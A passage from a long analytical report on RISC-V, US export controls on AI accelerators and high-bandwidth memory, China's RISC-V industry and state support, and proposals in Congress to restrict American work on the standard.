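| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is outside both groups if its TPP is below 4,800. The summary of the latest revision, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions no change to these numbers, but the revision changes where they apply. BIS dropped a worldwide licence requirement that it had never enforced, kept the one for China and other countries of concern, and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on.

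Under the text, a designer cannot avoid the limits by using chiplets. It adds up the TPP of every processing unit "on the integrated circuit", and the control list's examples of integrated circuits include those with several dies in one package. The area is the combined area of all the logic dies. If each of the firm's four dies has a TPP of 1,500, any one of them alone would be below the lowest threshold, but the package has a TPP of 6,000 and is in the upper group. This is true whether the dies communicate over UCIe or a private link, and even if four different companies designed them.

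With 880 mm² of logic, the firm's package falls outside both groups only if its TPP stays below 2,400. That means less than 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or under 40% of the published rate of one Tenstorrent Blackhole. Nvidia designed its H20 for China to almost exactly this limit, with a TPP of 2,368.

Blackhole shows how little the instruction set matters to the calculation. According to Tenstorrent's slides, the full design performs 774 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 774 × 8 = 6,192. The version with 120 Tensix cores would have a TPP of about 5,300 at the same clock speed, which is also above 4,800. Even with only 108 cores, and a TPP of about 4,780, the chip's density would keep it in the upper group unless its die were larger than 807 mm², which is close to the maximum a lithography machine can print. Replacing the small RISC-V cores with Arm cores would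 leave the TPP practically the same, because the matrix units do the arithmetic.

### Finding a foundry

A foundry cannot simply accept a customer's description of its chip. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer known for RISC-V processors, after a die that Sophgo had ordered matched one in a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. A rule that BIS (2025) issued the following January made foundries and packaging companies assume the worst. They must presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a newer one is a data-centre chip in the upper group. The 2025 text gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

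1. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised states the chip's TPP and density.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list makes the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit on transistors was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A foundry may estimate the number by multiplying the die's area by the process's transistor density. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, typical of a 7-nanometre process, 30 billion transistors fit on about 330 mm². The second and third routes were therefore useful for small and medium-sized chips but not for large accelerators. They also required someone outside China to know what the finished package would contain, so a foundry could not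 use them for bare dies that it shipped to a Chinese packager.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of these two routes. The approved list had 24 packaging companies, six of them Korean. The November 2026 rule closed both routes to any designer that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Russia, another country of concern or one of the five newly added countries. According to 이, BIS wanted to stop Chinese owners from setting up shell companies in South-East Asia and splitting designs into pieces below the transistor limit.

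The rules also burden genuine start-ups in those countries. A Malaysian company that designs a modest 12-nanometre network chip must now get BIS's approval as a designer, or its foundry will need a licence. Free standards are supposed to help such newcomers, but they don't remove these requirements.

The presumption matters less to the Seoul firm, because its accelerator is in the upper group anyway. The firm can receive its own chips from TSMC without a licence, since South Korea is not on the list of destinations that require one, and it can sell them in most rich countries. Selling to China would be much harder. The case-by-case review that BIS (2026) introduced in January covers only chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, and the accelerator's eight HBM4 stacks would provide about 16,000 GB/s.

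A weaker version with older memory could meet both limits, but the eased license review applies only to exports from the United States that have passed independent tests in an American laboratory. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An accelerator shipped directly from a packaging plant in Taiwan to a customer in China therefore does not qualify for the eased review.

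The Shanghai firm's realistic choice is SMIC. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips, so SMIC has to print fine patterns with older machines in several exposures, which takes longer and causes more defects. Splitting the logic into four dies recovers a good part of the lost yield, as the earlier calculation showed. But SMIC's advanced lines have limited capacity, and a start-up has to compete for it with Huawei, a far bigger customer with strong political support.

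### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is probably the Shanghai firm's most urgent problem. It makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip (AI Frontiers, *High-Bandwidth Memory*, 2026). Downing reported in late November that no Chinese company yet makes it in volume (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026).

Until December 2024, US rules restricted AI chips but not separate memory stacks. A new package of controls then extended the country-wide restrictions to HBM, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The HBM rule covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of package. A current HBM stack has roughly 8 GB/s per square millimetre. Blackhole's GDDR6 chips have about 0.4, so the rule does not affect them.

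The definition applies whether or not the memory follows a JEDEC standard. It also covers a stack on a logic die that serves only as a control interface. The proposal by Das Sharma and colleagues to put such a die under the memory and connect it over UCIe would therefore not exempt HBM from the control. Even LPDDR could be controlled if a new package made the connection dense enough.

An HBM stack already packaged with a processor is exempt if the package's main function is processing. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this exemption in late 2024 and early 2025 by attaching Samsung's stacks loosely to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove the memory. According to AI Frontiers, SemiAnalysis infers from the companies' return to normal revenues that this trade has stopped.

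Stockpiling did more to weaken the control. The US government signalled for nine months that restrictions were coming, then allowed another month before they took effect. In those ten months, Chinese companies, chiefly Huawei, reportedly bought 13 million HBM stacks from Samsung, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each. A new company has no such reserve. Chinese chip makers have turned to unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised their accelerator prices by 20% to 50%, partly because of the cost of memory.

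CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is the country's main hope for a domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In late October 2026 it planned to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Reuters reported that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output met the specification, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. If those yields apply to finished stacks, CXMT would have to make 27 to 40 to get eight good ones, while SK Hynix would need 11 or 12. A government that badly wants accelerators may accept the cost for a time, but the wasted output also reduces how many accelerators its companies can build.

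AI Frontiers estimated in February that Chinese manufacturers could make about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100, but called the figure highly uncertain. It now looks too high. Huawei ships HBM under its own name but, as Downing points out, doesn't name the source. Part of Huawei's supply is therefore hard to explain from public information.

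The controls on HBM itself remain in force, but the controls on making it are weaker. When BIS tightened them in December 2024, it left CXMT off the Entity List (foreign organisations to which exports need a licence) after Japan lobbied on behalf of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron. CXMT can also buy older lithography machines from Japanese and Dutch companies. By one estimate in AI Frontiers, it already had enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

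Another rule would apply Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed firms, but BIS suspended it in November 2025 during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

The Seoul firm can legally buy HBM, and two of the three manufacturers are Korean, but it has to queue behind Nvidia and the other large buyers. It could avoid the queue by using GDDR6, as Tenstorrent does.

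### Packaging

Once the Shanghai firm has dies and memory, it needs a company to join them. This is easier to obtain than logic or memory because an interposer is mostly wiring, which a factory can print with equipment several generations old, and China already has a large packaging industry. At the Semicon China trade fair in 2026, JCET showed packaging for HBM3E with 960 GB/s per stack, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. But JCET cannot make the memory, so it can package only as many stacks as other companies supply.

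Few suppliers outside China offer packaging, which also serves as a checkpoint for the US rules. A packager sees all the dies and the memory together, so it can count totals for the whole package, which a foundry that makes only one of the dies can't do. A designer that buys chiplets from several foundries still has to send them to one place for assembly. More use of chiplets could therefore make packagers more important to export controls, at least as long as most of the good ones are in countries that cooperate with Washington.

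### Software that makes the chip usable

The firm now has hardware, but nobody can run a model on it yet, so it has no customers. A framework such as PyTorch breaks a model into operations like matrix multiplication and addition. A kernel is a routine that performs one or more of these operations on a particular chip. The compiler decides which kernels to run, in what order, and where in memory to keep the results.

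Well-written kernels can matter as much as a better chip. Suppose a model adds a constant to each of a billion one-byte numbers, which take up 1 GB, and then sets the negative ones to zero. Two separate kernels would each read the whole gigabyte from memory and write it back, moving 4 GB in total. A combined kernel does both steps while the numbers are on the chip, so it moves only 2 GB. At Blackhole's memory bandwidth of 512 GB/s, this cuts the time from about 8 milliseconds to 4.

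A designer needs many such kernels, in versions for different number formats and matrix sizes. Most models use only a small fraction of PyTorch's more than 2,000 operations, but new models bring new combinations, and customers expect those to work within days. Mistakes are hard to notice because a faulty kernel may make a model's answers slightly worse without crashing the program, and the customer may blame the chip.

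RISC-V does not supply these kernels, so both versions of the firm must do this work. The Shanghai firm may even have an advantage, because Chinese customers who cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have more reason to tolerate immature software than customers elsewhere, who can buy enough.

### AI systems that write kernels and design cores

AI may lower the software barrier considerably. AI systems are well suited to writing kernels because a computer can check most of the work. It runs each candidate, compares the output with a trusted version and measures the time. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had achieved a 23% speedup in a matrix multiplication kernel used to train the Gemini models. The system also simplified an arithmetic circuit for the TPU, and Google's engineers checked the change and adopted it for an upcoming chip.

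A company with excellent tools and engineers made these improvements to mature products. A start-up with a new instruction set has fewer examples for a model to learn from. It can compensate with good documentation and a simulator that lets the model test and correct its code. RISC-V also helps a little, because models have been trained on plenty of ordinary RISC-V code and only the matrix instructions are unfamiliar.

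AI systems can design simple processors too, and researchers often choose RISC-V because the specification is free and the test programs are public. In 2025, a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described QiMeng, a system that had designed a RISC-V core automatically, and compared the core's performance with that of Arm's Cortex-A53, a phone processor from 2012. In 2026, the American start-up Verkor described an AI agent that took a simple RISC-V core from a short written specification to a finished layout in about 12 hours. Cores like these are much slower than the best server processors, but a control core inside an accelerator does not have to be fast.

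For the hypothetical firm, the larger saving would be in verification, the biggest part of the design work. An AI system can write tests and investigate failures around the clock. The firm would still want strong evidence that the design was correct before it paid for a set of masks, because an AI system that misreads the specification may make the same mistake in the design and in the tests. Mathematical proofs and independent reference models reduce this risk, and RISC-V has public tools for both.

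Cheaper engineering would help the Seoul firm and the Shanghai firm about equally, but it would not give either of them another wafer or memory stack. It would affect American control most in EDA, the one chokepoint in the table that consists almost entirely of software. Writing a competitive place-and-route tool has taken companies decades, partly because so few people knew how. If AI systems supply that skill, the remaining obstacle is getting a foundry to trust the tools that check a layout before it makes the chip. TSMC has little reason to accept a new Chinese tool, but SMIC has a strong reason to help one succeed and can give its developers the confidential process data they need.

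## China's adoption of RISC-V

Chinese chip designers have more reason than most to want an instruction set that nobody can withhold. Most of their products depend on Arm or x86 processors, and export controls have disrupted access to both. In May 2019, the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, and Arm suspended work with the company for several months, until Arm concluded that its newer designs originated in Britain and fell outside the US rules. In June, the US government listed Hygon, which made x86 server chips under a licence from AMD, and AMD said it would not license newer technology to Hygon.

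In December 2022, the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell Alibaba its fastest server cores, the Neoverse V series, because it expected the American and British governments to refuse export licences. Alibaba still had the slower Neoverse N2, which it uses in its Yitian 710 server processor. Arm has tested small language models on that processor.

Arm withheld a core design rather than the instruction set, but the effect on Alibaba was much the same because an ordinary licensee cannot design its own Arm cores. With RISC-V, Alibaba could design a fast core without anyone's consent, but its most serious attempt, the XuanTie C950, did not appear until March 2026, more than three years later.

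RISC-V also has competitors within China. Hygon kept developing x86 chips and by June 2026 was presenting a 128-core server processor (Mujtaba, 2026, *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon*). Huawei designs its own Arm-compatible server cores, and Loongson has created its own instruction set. A Chinese bank with decades of x86 software will usually find a Hygon server easier to adopt than a RISC-V one. Sun Yanbang, a co-founder of the RISC-V company SpacemiT, acknowledged at an industry summit in Shenzhen in October that replacing a system that already works might have too little commercial value. He saw better prospects in robots, edge devices and infrastructure for AI agents, where customers have not yet settled on their software (21st Century Business Herald, 2026, *第六届RISC-V中国峰会*).

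### State support

China's best-known national policy on RISC-V may never have come into force. Pan and Goh reported for Reuters in March 2025 (*China to publish policy to boost RISC-V chip use nationwide, sources say*) that eight government bodies, including the industry and science ministries, were drafting guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips and could publish it that month. No public sign has emerged that they issued it, although Chinese ministries sometimes circulate such documents privately. Without the text, it is impossible to tell whether the guidance would have required state bodies to buy RISC-V products, which would matter far more than encouragement.

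In April 2026, Xiong Jijun, a vice minister of industry, named faster deployment of RISC-V among the priorities for the five-year plan that runs to 2030, according to China Policy's *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities*. An earlier plan for the electronics industry, translated in CSET's *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry*, set out the wider aim, calling for more vigorous import substitution in semiconductors generally.

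Much of the practical support comes from cities, research institutes and industry groups. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* describes incentives for designers in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and, more recently, Wuhan. Other cities are at least considering incentives. The Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Information Technology had a study in December 2025 that compared what the leading cities were doing. By October 2026, organisations across China had offered more than 300 settings where suppliers could try out RISC-V products, most of them in Shenzhen. These trials may help a young company more than a subsidy would, because they can provide a first customer willing to tolerate faults.

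Nine chip companies, including Alibaba's T-Head and the Baidu-backed StarFive, formed a patent alliance in 2023. Members share the patents on their processor designs, which the free RISC-V specification does not cover, and license them to others. This makes lawsuits among Chinese designers less likely, but the alliance cannot protect members from lawsuits by Arm, Intel or other companies outside it.

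The Beijing Open-Source Chip Research Institute brings together the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Tencent and Alibaba. It develops XiangShan, a fast processor core whose design anyone may download. The Academy has more than 600 researchers working on RISC-V hardware and 400 on software, according to its *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026). Few start-ups could pay for a team of that size, and none would have much reason to give away its work. The Academy's software group has built openRuyi, an operating system specifically for RISC-V processors.

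Chinese organisations also have considerable influence over the standard. CSIS counted 12 Chinese organisations among the 24 premier members of RISC-V International, compared with nine from the United States. Premier members hold seats on the board and the technical committee. Those from either country can push the standard towards their own products, but they cannot close it to others.

### Alibaba's XuanTie cores

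Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, designs the XuanTie cores and licenses them to other chip companies. By early 2024, DAMO reported more than 300 customers and cumulative shipments of over four billion units, according to Design & Reuse. Shipments that large can only come from small, cheap chips. With the C930 of early 2025 and the C950, Alibaba is also trying to enter the server market.

The C950 can decode eight instructions per clock cycle. It looks through more than 1,000 upcoming instructions for any whose inputs are ready, so it can keep working while others wait for data from memory. TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the core runs at up to 3.2 GHz and scores over 70 on SPECint2006, which uses ordinary programs to measure single-core speed. That is about 22 points per GHz. Alibaba reported about 15 for the C930, so the C950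 does nearly 50% more work per clock cycle.

| Core | Clock | SPEC CPU2006 score per GHz | Score at that clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| XuanTie C930 (2025) | not compared here | about 15 | |
| XuanTie C950 (2026) | up to 3.2 GHz | about 22 | over 70 |
| XiangShan, as measured by March 2026 | 2.1 GHz in SpacemiT's V100 | 16.5 | about 35, if the V100 matches it |
| XiangShan Kunminghu V3 (October 2026) | no product yet | 22 | |
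| Apple M1 laptop chip (2020) | 3.2 GHz | about 22 | about 70 |

The table includes a laptop chip, Apple's M1, because makers of current servers no longer publish scores on this benchmark. SPEC retired the 2006 version in 2018, and AMD, Intel and their customers report results on its successor, but AnandTech still used the old version when it tested the M1. Compilers and settings differ, so the match with the C950 is only approximate, but it suggests that Alibaba's core is very good, though several years behind the best.

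A server processor also needs many such cores and enough memory bandwidth to supply them with data. The C950 chip that Alibaba has described has 64 cores. AMD's 2024 generation of EPYC processors already went up to 192, on TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process. Alibaba reports that its technology for connecting cores retains about 78% of ideal performance at 128 cores, so 128 cores do the work of about 100. That is respectable, but a single-core score does not measure this loss.

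Alibaba's own comparisons are hard to use. Huanqiu reported that the C950 beat "some mainstream products" by more than 30% in cloud networking and storage after Alibaba tuned the hardware and software together, but it did not name the products. Nick Brown of the University of Edinburgh, one of the first outsiders to use the C950, called it the first RISC-V CPU that could be compared with mainstream server processors. He said this at Alibaba's launch event, but he is a specialist who has tested many RISC-V chips, so his opinion deserves more weight than the 30% figure.

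The C950 is a core design that customers can build into their own chips, in clusters of up to eight cores, according to CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026). It follows the RVA23 profile, so it should run standard Linux software. But its matrix instructions are Alibaba's own version of the attached matrix extension, which RISC-V International has not finished. Customers who write AI routines for these instructions will have to change their code if the final standard differs.

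Alibaba also sells a kit for customers who want to modify the core, with models, tests and programming tools. This should reduce the cost of verification, which otherwise discourages small companies from using the freedom RISC-V gives them. Customers still depend on one supplier for the core, as they would with Arm, but that supplier is Chinese.

### XiangShan and the new server chips

XiangShan involves no such dependence, because its design is public. Its developers aimed for the Kunminghu generation to match the performance of Arm's Neoverse N2, the core that Chinese companies could still license after 2022, so at best Kunminghu gave them a free equivalent of a core they could already license. Version 3, which the Beijing institute released in October, reaches 22 points per GHz by the institute's figures, and the target for the next version is 26. If a chip maker can run version 3 at 3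 GHz or more, it will be about as fast as the C950.

Designs take a long time to become products, however. SpacemiT says its V100, announced in October 2026, is the first CPU to include Kunminghu. Only six of the chip's 46 cores are XiangShan cores, running at up to 2.1 GHz, while the other 40 are SpacemiT's own X100 cores, running at up to 2.4 GHz, according to ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026).

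Several other server chips appeared around the same time, and some include circuits for AI.

- The LX500, from the start-up Lanxin, has 48 RISC-V cores and an AI unit that performs 75 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 600, far below the lowest US threshold. The AI unit shares the CPU's memory, so data doesn't have to travel to a separate card and back.
- Sophgo's SRM31 is a server with a 64-core RISC-V processor at 2.6 GHz and a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. If a single chip did all that arithmetic, its TPP would be 8,000, well inside the upper control group. Sophgo is the company that TSMC stopped supplying in 2024, so the question of who makes its chips is at least as interesting as their speed.
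- ZTE's chip subsidiary designed the Zhufeng 200 as the host processor for large groups of accelerators.

These figures come from the companies, and most of the chips are too new for independent tests. Users are more cautious than the makers. Chen Zhibiao, who runs the database company YashanDB, said in October that his software now worked on RISC-V but was still much slower in the tasks that mattered most. Asanović told the same summit that moving software to RISC-V was relatively easy and that tuning it was the next step. He expected replacing other processors in data centres to take a long time. Lanxin's marketing chief for software partnerships thought RISC-V servers would become reasonably convenient to use by 2035.

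### Thirty tokens per second without a GPU

On 19 August 2026, DAMO Academy announced that the C950 could run Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, at 30 tokens per second without a GPU. The first token arrived within 1.9 seconds. 钟 (2026), in *阿里玄铁C950成全球首款原生运行27B大模型的RISC-V服务器CPU*, describes the rate as measured, but Alibaba made the measurement.

The speed is plausible. Qwen gives distinct names to models that use only some of their weights for each token, and this one appears to use all of them. At four bits per weight, the model is 13.5 GB, so reading it 30 times a second requires 405 GB/s of memory bandwidth. A server with eight channels of fast DDR5 memory has about 410 GB/s in theory and less in practice, but twelve channels would be enough. With 8-bit weights, the requirement doubles to 810 GB/s, which ordinary server memory can't supply.

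Software can also reach such a rate by guessing several tokens ahead and checking all the guesses in a single reading of the weights. AMD reports up to 24.5 tokens per second for the same model on its Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a processor for compact PCs. At four bits per weight, that rate would normally require about 330 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The chip has only 256 GB/s, so AMD probably used this method or compressed the weights further. Alibaba may have done the same.

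| Hardware | Qwen3.8-27B, tokens per second | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba C950, server CPU | 30 | Alibaba |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395, PC processor with a built-in GPU | up to 24.5 | AMD |
| AMD Radeon AI PRO R9700, graphics card | up to 51.8 | AMD |

So a 64-core server chip is slightly faster at this task than a good PC and much slower than a single graphics card. It is even further behind a data-centre accelerator. With 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, one GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack could read the same weights nearly 600 times a second and serve many users with each reading.

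Alibaba's claims of being first also warrant caution. According to Huanqiu, the company presented the C950 in March as the first CPU to run models with hundreds of billions of parameters natively, but hobbyists had already run DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1 on AMD server CPUs in early 2025. If the C950 could run models that large in March, it is unclear why running a 27-billion-parameter model was a milestone for RISC-V in August, unless the earlier results came from simulations or partial tests.

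The demonstration is useful to a company that wants to run a modest model on servers it needs anyway for other work, but the C950 is not a substitute for an accelerator.

### Who makes the C950

Alibaba said it had verified the C950 on a 5-nanometre process but did not name the manufacturer. Nikkei's sources thought it might be TSMC, according to TrendForce. 钟 states without a source that it is TSMC, probably repeating that suggestion as fact.

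If Nikkei's sources are right, the C950 core, which frees Alibaba from Arm, still depends on TSMC, a foundry that follows US export rules. Until November 2026, a test chip with a few cores could have shipped without a licence because it would have been well under the 30-billion-transistor limit. A full 64-core product might have exceeded the limit, since Alibaba's 128-core Yitian 710 has about 60 billion transistors and the C950's cores are probably larger. Chinese-owned designers can no longer qualify this way, so TSMC would need a licence to deliver either chip to Alibaba unless BIS had approved Alibaba as a designer.

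Alibaba's term "verified" could describe a small test chip, and a successful test does not show that the company can obtain the product in quantity. Analysts consulted by CNBC expected limited manufacturing capacity to keep Alibaba from expanding production much.

SMIC is the obvious alternative, but a C950 made there would probably run slower or use more power, and it would compete with Huawei's accelerators for manufacturing capacity. If the Chinese government had to choose, it might well prefer the accelerators, because domestic Arm-compatible and x86 server chips can do most of what the C950 does.

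RISC-V did help Alibaba in one respect, because nobody can now deny it a fast core, as Arm did in 2022 by refusing to supply one. The remaining control is over manufacturing at the foundry, and it would apply equally to a chip with Arm cores.

### Does China ship half of all RISC-V chips?

Chinese officials and many news reports say that China accounts for half of the world's RISC-V chips. The claim seems to have started as a forecast of core shipments. According to DIGITIMES, He Ning, chief technology officer of the Beijing company ESWIN, said at the RISC-V summit in China in August 2023 that China's share of RISC-V core shipments would reach about 50% before 2027. TMTPost (2023) reported the same month that China was expected to account for about half of core shipments from 2021 to 2027, citing only "public data". The two statements probably come from the same market forecast.

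In January 2023, RISC-V International's *RISC-V Celebrates Momentum of 2022 and Accelerating Adoption in 2023* (2023) announced that the industry had shipped ten billion RISC-V cores to date. The later version in Design & Reuse is that the world produced ten billion RISC-V chips in 2022 and China made half of them. That version presents a cumulative count of cores as one year's production of chips, and a forecast as fact.

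The later version is also implausible. According to Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, companies shipped about two billion chips with RISC-V cores in 2021, compared with 29.2 billion for Arm. Shipping ten billion RISC-V chips in 2022 would have meant a fivefold increase in a single year.

In July 2025, Shi Huikang, a deputy director of a department in China's industry ministry, said that China had contributed more than half of the RISC-V chips shipped in 2024. He cited unnamed statistics, according to GMT8 Press' *Minister of Industry and Information Technology Shi Huikang*, whose title wrongly calls him the minister. He may be right, since China makes enormous numbers of cheap electronic devices and its designers were early to put RISC-V in them. But it is unclear whether the figure covers chips designed by Chinese companies, made in Chinese factories, or used in products assembled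 in China.

Counting chips gives a very different result from counting cores. The billion RISC-V cores that Nvidia shipped in 2024, at 10 to 40 per chip, amount to only 25 to 100 million chips. A Chinese maker of single-core controllers for earphones or light bulbs could ship more chips than Nvidia with a tenth as many cores. Neither count is very informative about AI, because a controller that sells for less than a dollar adds as much to the total as a 64-core server processor.

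The market researcher Frost & Sullivan put China's market for RISC-V main processors at 37.7 billion yuan (a little over $5 billion) in 2025, up from 1.1 billion yuan in 2021. Nvidia earns as much as the 2025 figure in less than a week.

### What China's AI accelerators use

Most of China's AI arithmetic does not depend on RISC-V. Huawei's Ascend accelerators use Huawei's own instructions for a matrix unit that multiplies 16-by-16 blocks of numbers. Their general-purpose cores are Arm-compatible, as are the Kunpeng processors that Huawei usually installs as hosts. Cambricon grew out of research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where its founders published an instruction set for neural networks in 2016, with separate scalar, vector and matrix instructions. The company has developed its own instruction sets ever since. Biren builds GPUs with its own instructions and software.

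Alibaba is China's leading designer of RISC-V cores and also a large maker of accelerators, but it keeps the two separate. Its accelerators are the Zhenwu line, from T-Head. *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company calls the latest, the V900, the most powerful AI chip in China. Alibaba has not promoted Zhenwu as RISC-V, as it has its XuanTie cores, so Zhenwu's main arithmetic probably uses private instructions. Outsiders may soon be able to check, because a compiler's source code shows which instructions it generates, and *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026) reports that T-Head released Zhenwu's software stack as open source in July.

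| Accelerator | Instructions for the main arithmetic | Known role of RISC-V |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | Huawei's own | None; the general-purpose cores are Arm-compatible |
| Cambricon | Cambricon's own | None in the main arithmetic |
| Biren | Biren's own | None in the main arithmetic |
| Alibaba Zhenwu | Probably Alibaba's own | Not publicly documented |
| Stream Computing | RISC-V with added matrix instructions | Central |

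Any of these chips may also contain small RISC-V control cores, as Nvidia's do, but such cores would be easy to replace. Without RISC-V, Huawei, Cambricon and Biren could have built much the same accelerators, and the same shortage of advanced wafers and HBM would limit them.

Besides supporting RISC-V, China's industry ministry announced a scheme in April to let AI chips from different Chinese makers work together in one computing cluster. The scheme covers the connections between chips and lets each company keep its own instruction set.

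RISC-V could become more important to Chinese AI in host processors. AI agents spend much of their time running ordinary programs, searching files and calling other services, which are all tasks for CPUs. *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根* (半导体产业纵横, 2026), a commentary, predicts that RISC-V will win some of that work but will not displace Arm or x86 from high-end servers soon, because moving the software costs too much. If the United States cut off server CPUs as it has cut off the best accelerators, Chinese data centres would probably turn to Hygon and Huawei before RISC-V, at least for their existing software.

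The accelerators themselves will take longer to change. He Ning of ESWIN said in October that products with a standard matrix extension were still a year or two away, and that large-scale sales would take another two or three years. Chinese companies could then write their AI software for a common instruction set, if Huawei and Cambricon agreed to give up the ones their customers already rely on.

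## Proposals in the US Congress to restrict work on RISC-V

American engineers helped to write RISC-V, a standard that Chinese chip designers now use. In October 2023, four prominent members of Congress objected to this in statements to Reuters. It was the first major effort to limit American companies' work on RISC-V, but the four did not all ask for the same thing.

- Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, wanted the Commerce Department to make any American person or company get an export licence before engaging with Chinese entities on RISC-V.
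- Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted BIS to act and said he would pursue legislation if it did not.
- Marco Rubio, a Republican senator, wanted export controls broad enough to cover open-source chip architecture. He did not say how they should work.
- Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, feared that export-control law could not deal with open-source technology, in chips or in AI, and called for "a dramatic paradigm shift".

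Only Gallagher's proposal was specific enough to turn into a rule, and its scope depended heavily on the word "engaging". According to The China Project's *U.S. restriction on Chinese use of open-source microchip tech*, the word could mean working directly with Chinese firms, or it could include publishing an improvement that anyone in the world may use. The second reading would cover nearly everything Americans contribute to RISC-V.

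### The letter of November 2023

On 1 November a larger group of lawmakers wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Reuters counted 18 signers from both houses, but the text published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) lists 15, all House members, from both parties. They include John Moolenaar, who now chairs the committee, and Jim Banks, who has since become a senator.

The signers argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already gave Commerce the power it needed. They wanted the department to require a licence before US persons engaged with China on RISC-V "or other instruction set architecture", a broader scope than the public debate suggested. A licence requirement would let the government see what Americans and Chinese were working on together, and it would stop companies from sharing technical expertise without approval. The signers hoped for an open ecosystem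 among the United States and its allies from which China could not benefit, but they did not ask Commerce to forbid Chinese companies to use RISC-V.

They also asked Raimondo five questions, with answers due by 1 December. One was about the administration's plan to prevent Chinese dominance of RISC-V. The others were mostly about the security of products that contain RISC-V chips, including connected household devices and critical infrastructure, with little about AI computing.

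Some of the signers' evidence was weak. They repeated the doubtful claim that China shipped half of all RISC-V chips in 2022. Their one example of an AI company was Biren, whose accelerators do their main arithmetic with Biren's own instructions. Their stronger evidence was a new Chinese industry committee on RISC-V. Its leading participants included Huawei's chip-design company HiSilicon and the National University of Defense Technology, which are both on the Entity List.

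The Commerce Department replied in April 2024, more than four months after the deadline. The South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of open-source RISC-V chip technology* reports that the department was reviewing the risks and whether it had suitable powers to address them. The department added that it would have to be careful not to harm American companies in the international groups that work on RISC-V.

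Commerce does not appear to have published a result. CSIS mentioned no outcome when it described the review in 2025, and Warner did not mention the review when he wrote to the department 17 months after the reply. The review may have lapsed when the administration changed in January 2025, or officials may have finished it and kept the conclusions private.

### Warner's proposal of September 2025

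Warner's letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, is dated 30 September (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). It is a more careful document than the one from 2023. Warner praised open-source technology as a source of American influence and acknowledged that BIS has historically read its regulations as not applying to most such technology.

He was concerned about the governance of RISC-V International. Chinese firms held nearly half the seats on its board, he wrote, and two of them, Huawei and the processor designer Phytium, were on the Entity List. He urged Kessler to consider using BIS's authority over deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. BIS would apply it where American firms contribute to a project in which companies on the Entity List or the Denied Persons List hold governance roles. The Denied Persons List names people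 and companies that have lost their export privileges. He also asked BIS to identify the open-source and standards organisations in important technology fields and to write guidance for American companies on joining them.

Besides RISC-V, Warner named the PyTorch Foundation and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which writes a networking standard for supercomputers. Both organisations have Chinese members. If a listed company's board seat were enough to trigger a licence requirement, BIS could end up regulating much of the world's AI software as well as the RISC-V instruction set.

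### What the export rules already cover

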